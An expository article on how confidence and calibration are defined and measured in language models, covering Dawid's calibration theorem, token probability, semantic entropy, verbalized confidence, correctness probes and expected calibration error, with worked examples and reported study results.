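# Confidence, calibration and false belief in learned systems

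## Confidence, calibration and false belief as three separate things

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Language models, which produce text, and image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are familiar examples. These systems make some of their mistakes with 98 or 99 per cent confidence. Statisticians were studying how well confidence matches outcomes, often in weather forecasters, long before language models existed. Philosophers ask instead whether a machine that is confident and wrong holds a false belief, or any belief at all.

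In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta, which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. The model consistently gave the correct answer, hydrogen chloride. The researchers then put a few friendly sentences before the question, from a child who wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. This time the model answered "hydrogen gas" and gave the opening of that answer a probability of 0.98. When the researchers sampled ten more answers and grouped them by meaning, they found almost no variation.

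A confident error is a wrong answer given with near-certainty. Calling an error confident doesn't imply that the model believed anything. Many errors are not confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, was asked three times for the same person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers are false, since the real date is in autumn, but a model that changes its answer every time shows no sign of being sure.

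People who discuss such cases tend to confuse confidence, calibration and false belief. Confidence is the number attached to a single answer. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the system is right over many answers. False belief is a fact about one system and one proposition. A well-calibrated system can still be confidently wrong on a given question, and whether it believed its wrong answer is a separate question.

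### From scores to probabilities

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe where the numbers come from. A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For any text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means that the token is likelier to come next. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The final layer turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

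$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. A program then picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An image classifier typically ends with the same calculation, using category labels instead of tokens.

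Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 6, 2 and 1. The leading token gets a probability of 0.976 at a temperature of 1, 0.82 at a temperature of 2, and 0.9996 at a temperature of 0.5. Only the user's setting changes, while the network and its scores stay the same. Someone has to choose the temperature, and Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the one used in training, typically 1.

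A token's probability is also different from the probability that a proposition is true. A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, and different words can express the same one. "Hydrogen gas" and "H₂" are different tokens, but as answers to the acid question they express the same proposition. Different propositions can also begin with the same word. The wrong answer to the acid question, "hydrogen gas", and the right one, "hydrogen chloride", both do, so a probability of 0.98 on the opening token does not show which of the two the model was more likely to give. The agreement in meaning among the ten sampled answers is better evidence that the model was sure.

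A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and it is a state of the believer. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. The question is unsettled, so a more neutral term, confidence estimate, is useful. A confidence estimate is a number that someone obtains from a system and interprets as the system's probability of being right, whether or not it reflects a credence.

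Strict certainty is a credence of exactly 1, while near-certainty is a credence above some stated high threshold, such as 0.95. For most practical purposes, 0.9999 and 1 are interchangeable, but they are quite different mathematically. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, because every other token keeps some positive probability, although a computer may round it to 0. A model can write "100%" when asked how sure it is, whether or not it has a credence of 1.

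### What calibration measures

The standard definition comes from forecasting. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the events to which he gives a probability of 30 per cent happen in the long run. For a system that answers questions, calibration means that among the answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

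Three imaginary systems, each with 1,000 answers, show how little this has to do with any single answer.

| System | Confidence on every answer | Right answers | Calibrated? | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 990 | Yes | 10 |
| B | 0.6 | 1,000 | No | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 700 | Yes | 0 |

System A is calibrated even though it is confidently wrong ten times, because a confidence of 0.99 implies ten errors in a thousand answers. If it had got every answer right, it would have been slightly miscalibrated. System B is badly miscalibrated even though it is never wrong, and System C is wrong 300 times without being overconfident.

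None of the three has any discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Dawid similarly notes that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but not very useful.

Real systems come close to each pattern. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked language models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, ran each question three times, and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence on those answers was 94.5, and 94.8 per cent were right, so it was very well calibrated on them but still made five confident errors (if 90 is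 the threshold). OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9 per cent were right, so it was poorly calibrated and made 21 confident errors. Some of the errors counted for these models may have been correct answers, because Sánchez later found that the grading program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million".

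In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found a model that behaved something like system B. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo trivia questions together with explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. The model answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly, but its average confidence was only 82 per cent.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8, with no useful difference between right and wrong answers. About 68 per cent of its factual answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The model failed on accuracy, calibration and discrimination, but these do not always go together. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

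### The exception at exactly 1

A single false answer shows that a system is miscalibrated only if the system gave that answer a confidence of exactly 1. Calibration requires all answers at that confidence to be right, so in any finite set one mistake breaks it. At 0.99, System A could be wrong ten times and still be calibrated.

A credence of 1 has a second peculiarity: evidence cannot lower it. A Bayesian reasoner, one who revises credences by the rules of probability, responds to evidence $E$ by moving the credence in a hypothesis $H$ to

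$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \cap E)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(H) = 1$, then the cases in which $E$ holds and $H$ fails have probability zero, so $P(H \wedge E) = P(E)$. The new credence, $P(H \wedge E)/P(E)$, is therefore 1 again for any $E$ with nonzero probability. If $E$ contradicts $H$, then $P(E) = 0$ and the fraction is undefined. Some philosophers, including Kim and colleagues, avoid this by taking conditional probability as basic and dropping the fraction, but that goes beyond the ordinary rule.

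By contrast, a credence of 0.99 in $H$ means odds of 99 to 1 in favour. Evidence that is a thousand times likelier if $H$ is false turns those odds into 99 to 1,000, and the credence falls to about 0.09. This is the case for what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which is to give no possible event a probability of zero, and hence no proposition that might be false a probability of 1. Dawid applies the rule only to events that one cannot reasonably ignore, because a dart has to land somewhere on the board even though the probability of any exactly specified point is zero.

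Language models do not update like this. Kim and colleagues measured GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on science questions. It averaged 0.85 with no added evidence and rose to 0.94 with a helpful passage, which is the right direction. But it fell to 0.71 with an irrelevant passage, which should have had no effect. Passages that contradicted the facts lowered accuracy from 67 to 57 per cent but barely changed confidence. So a model that writes "100%" may give a different figure after the next paragraph of text, whereas a true credence of 1 would be permanent.

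### Calibrated on which questions?

If a system gives 200 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 180 are right, it is calibrated on that set. Suppose, though, that it got 99 of 100 history questions right and 81 of 100 medical ones. It is then underconfident in history and overconfident in medicine, and the two errors cancel in the overall result. A doctor who relies on that result will get 19 wrong answers per hundred medical questions, where a confidence of 0.9 implies ten.

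Calibration also depends on the conditions of a test. Sánchez ran the same 41 questions on the same model, changing only the contents of the folder so that the relevant documents were buried among irrelevant ones. For answers with confidence of 90 or above, Fable 5's average confidence hardly changed, at 93.5, but its accuracy fell to 88.9 per cent. A statement that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions and the conditions.

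Calibration stops being a usable notion when the set of answers is small enough. In a set of one, the share of right answers is either 0 or 1, so no confidence in between can match it. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in the philosophy of science, for this reason criticises long-run frequency as irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. It proposes treating calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion.

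The set of answers used to measure calibration must also be chosen without regard to which answers were right. Selecting only system A's ten errors gives a group of answers with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of zero, but the selection itself causes that mismatch. A list of a model's confident errors, however long, is not evidence of bad calibration unless someone also counts the confident answers that were right.

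### Why miscalibration is invisible from the inside

Dawid's 1982 paper is mostly about how forecasters should regard their own calibration, and its main result is odd. He considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day for the next, and who learns every outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster is coherent: his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and so no combination of bets that he regards as fair can guarantee him a loss. Somebody now selects days for a test. The rule for selecting a day may use anything known the day before, but it may not use the outcome. Among the days selected up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the share on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast. Dawid proves that the forecaster must give probability 1 to this: if the number of selected days grows without limit, then

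$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

One possible rule selects the days with forecasts close to 30 per cent. The forecaster must then be sure that it will rain on about 30 per cent of those days. He expects to be calibrated on this test and on every other test that meets the condition.

In Dawid's proof, the forecaster expects the error in each day's forecast to be zero, given everything he knows that day, because if he expected more rain, he would have forecast more. Dawid weights the errors by 1 for the first selected day, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and shows that the weighted sum converges. A standard lemma then implies that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero.

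Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below, and that over many days 80 per cent of the maxima fall above his forecasts. An onlooker would tell him to aim higher, but it would be incoherent for him to recalibrate in this way. He knew the whole record to date when he made each forecast, so his forecasts already reflect whatever he thought he could learn from it. If he now shifts them, he gives two different probabilities to the same event on the same information. He is in effect strictly certain of his own long-run calibration and, as with any strict certainty, no evidence can change his mind.

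Dawid found this disturbing enough to doubt that rationality requires only coherence. He left open whether some probability distribution might correct itself over time, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less troubled because the theorem concerns an infinite limit, so no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it. He also thought that coherence was a weak requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be wrong.

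The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because they are not coherent, as the results with irrelevant passages show, and they usually answer a list of questions without learning how they did on the earlier ones. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that, without this feedback, a forecaster to whom the order of the questions makes no difference expects to be calibrated on them only if he also regards them as independent, so that the answer to one would tell him nothing about the others.

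GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5 percent over 123 answers, which implies about 121 right answers, but the grader counted 102. That count came from an answer key and could not have been derived from the model's confidence figures. A model can lower its confidence after reading a report of its mistakes, but someone outside the model has to write the report. Dawid saw no dilemma for constructed systems, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use them tentatively and change or discard them when their predictions go wrong.

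### What to ask about a confident error

An answer can't be called false until someone has settled which proposition it expressed. Simhi and colleagues list six examples of confident error, including the acid answer, and at least two of the others are doubtful. When asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, the model answered "species richness", which is the ecologists' term for exactly that, but the answer key listed "biodiversity". Another question asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key listed June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model named Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake.

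The system's measured confidence depends on the method used. On the species question, the first token had a probability of only 0.31, which indicates low confidence, but the sampled answers all had the same meaning, which indicates maximum confidence. A report of a confident error should therefore give the method along with the number.

It is harder to establish whether the answer was a belief, and good calibration is little help. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, then had them bet on the same events at given odds. Most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin. On real events, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and several did so less than half the time. Across all experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and its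 consistency in acting on its confidence averaged 0.17. If a belief is something that guides action, a model's stated confidence is weak evidence of belief, even where it is accurate.

The last question is why the system held to the answer, if it held to anything. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate wrong answers by models that lack the right information from wrong answers by models that have it. They tested this division by adjusting the models' internal activity to try to bring out correct answers. The adjustment removed up to 22 per cent of the errors where the model had the information, and under 8 per cent of those where it did not. The model that gave the acid answer had the right information, and a few sentences about a school project were enough to make it answer wrongly.

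## Getting a confidence estimate from a language model

There are four main ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. A user can look up the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is. A researcher with access to the network can train a small classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. These methods often give very different figures for the same answer.

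Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and gets these answers:

| Answer | Times given | City named |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 3 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The model names the wrong city eight times out of ten.

### Token probability

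The model gives each token of an answer a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the tokens of the answer $s$. The model computes the token probabilities anyway, so the method adds almost no computation, but companies do not always release them. OpenAI did not yet provide them for GPT-4 when Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it for *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

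The probability of a string of tokens can be low because the model is uncertain about the fact or because it can phrase the fact in several ways. If the shares in the table are the model's probabilities, "Sydney" has a probability of 0.3 and the full sentence has 0.2, although 70 per cent of the model's outputs name Sydney.

Long answers also get low probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which gives a typical probability per token. If each word is one token, the six-word sentence about Sydney goes from 0.2 to 0.76 while the one-word answer stays at 0.3, even though both name the same city and come from the same model. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

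Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is a single letter. But the model may also give some probability to tokens that aren't letters. Suppose "B" gets 0.3, the other letters share 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to words such as "The". The confidence in B is then 0.3, or 0.75 if divided by the letters' total of 0.4. Both versions are commonly used under the same name. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed both for five small open models on five tasks, with five versions of each prompt. Switching between the two changed the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066. Neither version suits a model that reasons before it answers, because its first token is a word such as "Let", whose probability has little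 to do with the final choice.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Counting how many answers agree requires only the answers themselves. In the example, seven out of ten name Sydney, which gives a confidence of 0.7. With thousands of questions, though, a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as the same if each implies the other, given the question, and uses a smaller language model to check each pair. The smaller model's judgements matched the researchers' own 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

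Once the answers are in groups, the program computes the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. For groups of seven, two and one:

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if no two did. Treating the five wordings in the table as five different answers gives an entropy of 1.56. The extra 0.76 comes entirely from the three ways of saying "Sydney", so nearly half of the apparent uncertainty is about wording rather than which city is the capital. Kuhn and colleagues' original version weights each group by its token probabilities instead of by a count, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well.

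Unlike agreement, entropy doesn't depend on which answer the model finally gives. If the final reply were "Melbourne", the entropy would still be 0.80, even though only one sample in ten supports that reply. Entropy is also not a probability, so it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated until someone converts it into one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, while entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.691.

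Estimating confidence by comparing sampled answers requires ten answers instead of one, plus up to 45 comparisons between them. The computation grows quickly for models that write long chains of reasoning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten continuations at each of up to 20 steps, so a single answer could require up to 200 extra continuations.

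Ten samples are also too few to identify near-certainty reliably. A model that gives an answer 75 per cent of the time will still give it in all ten samples in about 6 per cent of such tests. To show at the 5 per cent significance level that a model gives an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, one would need 59 samples that all agree.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason. In one of their examples, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method misses a falsehood the model has learned, because the model will repeat it every time and its semantic entropy will be zero. The grouping can also fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998",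 the program counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as unsure.

### Verbalized confidence

Anyone who can talk to a model can ask it for its confidence as a percentage, which takes only a few extra tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to answer such requests in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models tuned on human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that stated confidence was too high, especially on harder tasks.

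Suppose the model in the example states 95 per cent confidence in Sydney. The answer now has three confidence estimates: 0.3 from the tokens of "Sydney", 0.7 from agreement, and 0.95 from the model's statement. With a threshold of 0.95, the answer is a confident error only by the last measure.

The model produces "95" token by token, just as it produces "Sydney". The digits have their own probabilities, and nothing in the process forces the number to match how often the model would name Sydney. Sometimes the model doesn't give a readable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked Mistral-7B for a bare decimal after each of its answers. With one version of the original question, it gave a readable figure in only 0.2 per cent of cases on one task, but with other versions it did so in up to 100 per cent.

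According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a language model forms an internal representation of confidence while it is answering, before there is any sign that someone will ask for a rating. It retrieves this representation later, when it writes its confidence as a number. The representation accounts for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain.

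At least in small models, stated confidence can leave out much of the information in the model's token probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Google's Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the first token had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

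In one variant, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model gave to "True" as the confidence estimate, instead of a written number (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). The method scored 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, well below semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve as models got larger.

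### Correctness probes

A network represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them, in this case whether the model's answer is right. Building one requires access to the hidden states and a set of questions with known answers. The researcher records the hidden states as the model answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict those marks. Each new prediction then takes very little computation. Kadavath and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole language model to predict whether it would answer correctly.

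In Cacioli's test, the best probe scored 0.837 on the questions where Gemma's stated confidence was close to useless. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that can be used before the model has written any code. It takes the hidden state at the last token of a programming task and predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests. It scored 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

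A high score doesn't prove that the probe has found the model's own confidence, because hard questions often look hard, and an outsider who reads them could make many of the same predictions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this on answers whose first 48 tokens do not yet state a conclusion. A probe on the hidden states scored 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier that used only the words of the question and those 48 tokens. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did better than the classifier, and the hidden states did not beat it across questions. The hidden states did carry some signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty can't explain the difference.

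Probes also tend to fail on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final hidden states, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites a finding that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. It is safest to treat a correctness probe as a statistical predictor for one model and one kind of question. Whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones in general is a separate question.

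### Comparisons on the same questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit lets us compare stated confidence directly with token probability. They gave each of their five main models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 500 questions from each test. The clearest results came from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error of token probability | Calibration error of stated confidence |
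|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of the result for any model. Token probability was also unreliable (0.497 for Gemma). On the four easier tests, the gap between the two methods mostly disappeared or reversed, so stated confidence was worst on the questions these models knew least about.

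How well these methods work also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared token probability and stated confidence in English and 16 African languages, mainly on 500 four-option questions that professional translators had put into each language. Averaged over seven open models, token probability had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence did worse, at 0.71 and 0.54. The two methods had about the same calibration error in English, but in the African languages the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability.

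The models were only half as accurate in the African languages as in English, so their confidence estimates may have been poor simply because the questions were harder for them. Grimbly tried to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC also fell, to 0.54. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54 and 91 per cent of the AUROC gap remained. But accuracy in the African languages was still lower at almost every level of difficulty, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

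Grimbly also calculated the share of questions a model could answer if it took only those on which its confidence was highest and a person answered the rest. To keep the error rate no higher than in English, a model using token probability could answer only 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 50.8 per cent. A standard statistical correction cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share of questions the model could answer, because it rescales the confidence figures without changing their order. Repeated sampling did no better, and for the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples, the share was zero.

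Agreement among samples is informative but takes a lot of compute to measure, so an obvious idea is to train a model to state its confidence directly. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan and the success criteria. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5 per cent for none to 95 per cent for ten. Under the plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right. Nearly all of these had high targets, so the model saw hardly any examples of low confidence. After training, its AUROC on new questions had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2 to 49.6 per cent, which ended the experiment under the preregistered rules.

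In an unplanned step, Cacioli then retrained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same targets in random order, scored 0.501, so practice with the format can't explain the improvement. The retrained model stated either 5 or 95 per cent for nearly every answer. It was right on 77.1 per cent of the answers it rated at 95 and on 22.3 per cent of those it rated at 5, so the figures worked as a rough yes-or-no signal but not as probabilities. Accuracy was again about 7 points lower than before training.

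The targets counted right answers, which requires an answer key, so they did not measure self-consistency, despite the paper's title. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target in this experiment was 5 per cent. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency, but this also depends on the number of right answers among the samples, which nobody can count without knowing the correct answer. The experiment is better evidence that a small model can learn to flag questions it tends to get wrong. Whether it could learn this only from agreement among its answers is still open.

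### Faithful calibration

Ordinary calibration compares confidence with outcomes. Researchers call a model's stated confidence faithfully calibrated when it matches how likely the model is to give the same answer again. In the example, "It's probably Sydney, I'm about 70 per cent sure" is faithful even though the answer is wrong. A model that said "60 per cent" after every answer and was right 60 per cent of the time would be calibrated, but it would not be faithful if it gave some of those answers every time and others only occasionally.

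Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. For a response that makes $n$ claims, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|D_i - C_i\right|$$

$D_i$ is the decisiveness of claim $i$'s wording, measured as the probability a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. $C_i$ is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If that share is 0.7, a flat "It's Sydney" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.7, while a hedge that a reader takes to mean 70 per cent scores 1.

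The researchers sampled 20 further answers to each question and averaged the scores so that every level of agreement counted equally. On that scale, a model that never hedges gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they hardly ever hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets, but the hedges were only loosely related to the actual uncertainty.

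Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that getting a model to express its uncertainty faithfully is a more realistic goal than eliminating its errors. They find that most published methods for spotting wrong answers to factual questions have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5 per cent means withholding 52 per cent of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still means withholding about 28 per cent. A model that hedges can give all of its answers and let the user decide whether to rely on them. They think this is achievable because the model only has to report its own state, not determine whether that state matches the world. They accept that hedging doesn't help with errors the model makes consistently,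 because a faithful model would express confidence in those wrong answers.

The argument depends on a model having one internal confidence to report, and Gani and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. They measured confidence at each step of several models' reasoning in three ways, which gave different results for the same text. The decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with agreement among samples. How faithful a model appears could therefore depend heavily on which measure is used.

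Yona, Geva and Matias also cite findings that reasoning models are better at expressing their confidence. Gani and colleagues found the reverse when they compared two small models with versions fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, fine-tuning lowered the average decisiveness of the Llama model's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence by one measure rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompts adapted from *MetaFaith* (2025), which had made other models more faithful, had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

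The confidence that a word like "probably" signals can differ from one set of questions to another, even for the same model, so a reader who has learned what it signals on one set may misjudge it on the next. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, it measured how well a model's repeated answers agreed, on average, when the model used that phrase. Within one set of questions, this average predicted the agreement behind a new sentence fairly well. For GPT-5 the prediction was accurate to within 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on a different set.

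### Choosing a method

Someone with an ordinary chat account and one factual question will usually learn more by asking the question in several new conversations than by asking the model for a confidence percentage. Sampling is also the right choice for a researcher who wants to know what a model tends to answer, true or not, because agreement between samples measures that tendency. For multiple-choice questions and classification, token probability takes less compute than sampling, and it performed better than stated confidence on the hard tests described above.

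A company may do best with a probe if it runs its own model on one kind of question and can grade a few thousand answers. It would need to grade more answers whenever the questions change. Stated confidence is the easiest estimate to show users, but it is worth showing only after someone has checked it against outcomes on similar questions.

Errors that a model makes every time are the hardest to detect. Its samples will agree, its tokens may well have high probabilities, and if it reports its confidence faithfully, that will be high too. A probe has a better chance of catching these errors because it is trained on answers labeled correct or incorrect, not on how often the model agrees with itself. But for questions unlike those in the probe's training set, someone still has to look up the answer.

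## Checking confidence against outcomes

Researchers can't tell from a single answer whether its confidence was correct, so they check a whole set. They choose the questions and grading rules before they see any answers, then record a confidence for each answer using one of the methods in the previous section. They group answers with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct, and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

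The grading rules have to cover replies that are not usable answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. It dropped replies that its program could not read and 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe". It then kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, so that all the models were compared on the same questions. This cut one set of logic questions from 230 to 86, and the models may well have been unsure in many of the dropped replies. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead counted a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess with a confidence of 25 per cent, because leaving refusals out would favour a model that refuses the hard questions. But many of the refusals came from models that declined to quote copyrighted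 books, not from models that were unsure of the answer.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence and gets 75 of them right. The last two columns compare its errors with the average number a calibrated system would make.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Errors expected | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 6 | 12 |
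| 0.50 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 10 | 8 |

A reliability diagram graphs the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In this example, the points for 0.95 and 0.8 lie below the diagonal, where the system is overconfident, and the point for 0.5 lies above it, where the system is underconfident.

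### Calibration error

The usual one-number summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|a_b - c_b\right|$$

Group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, an average confidence of $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ of right answers. For the example:

$$ECE = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.105$$

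The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, it is 0.815 − 0.75 = 0.065. A variant of the ECE, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. In the example, it is 0.123.

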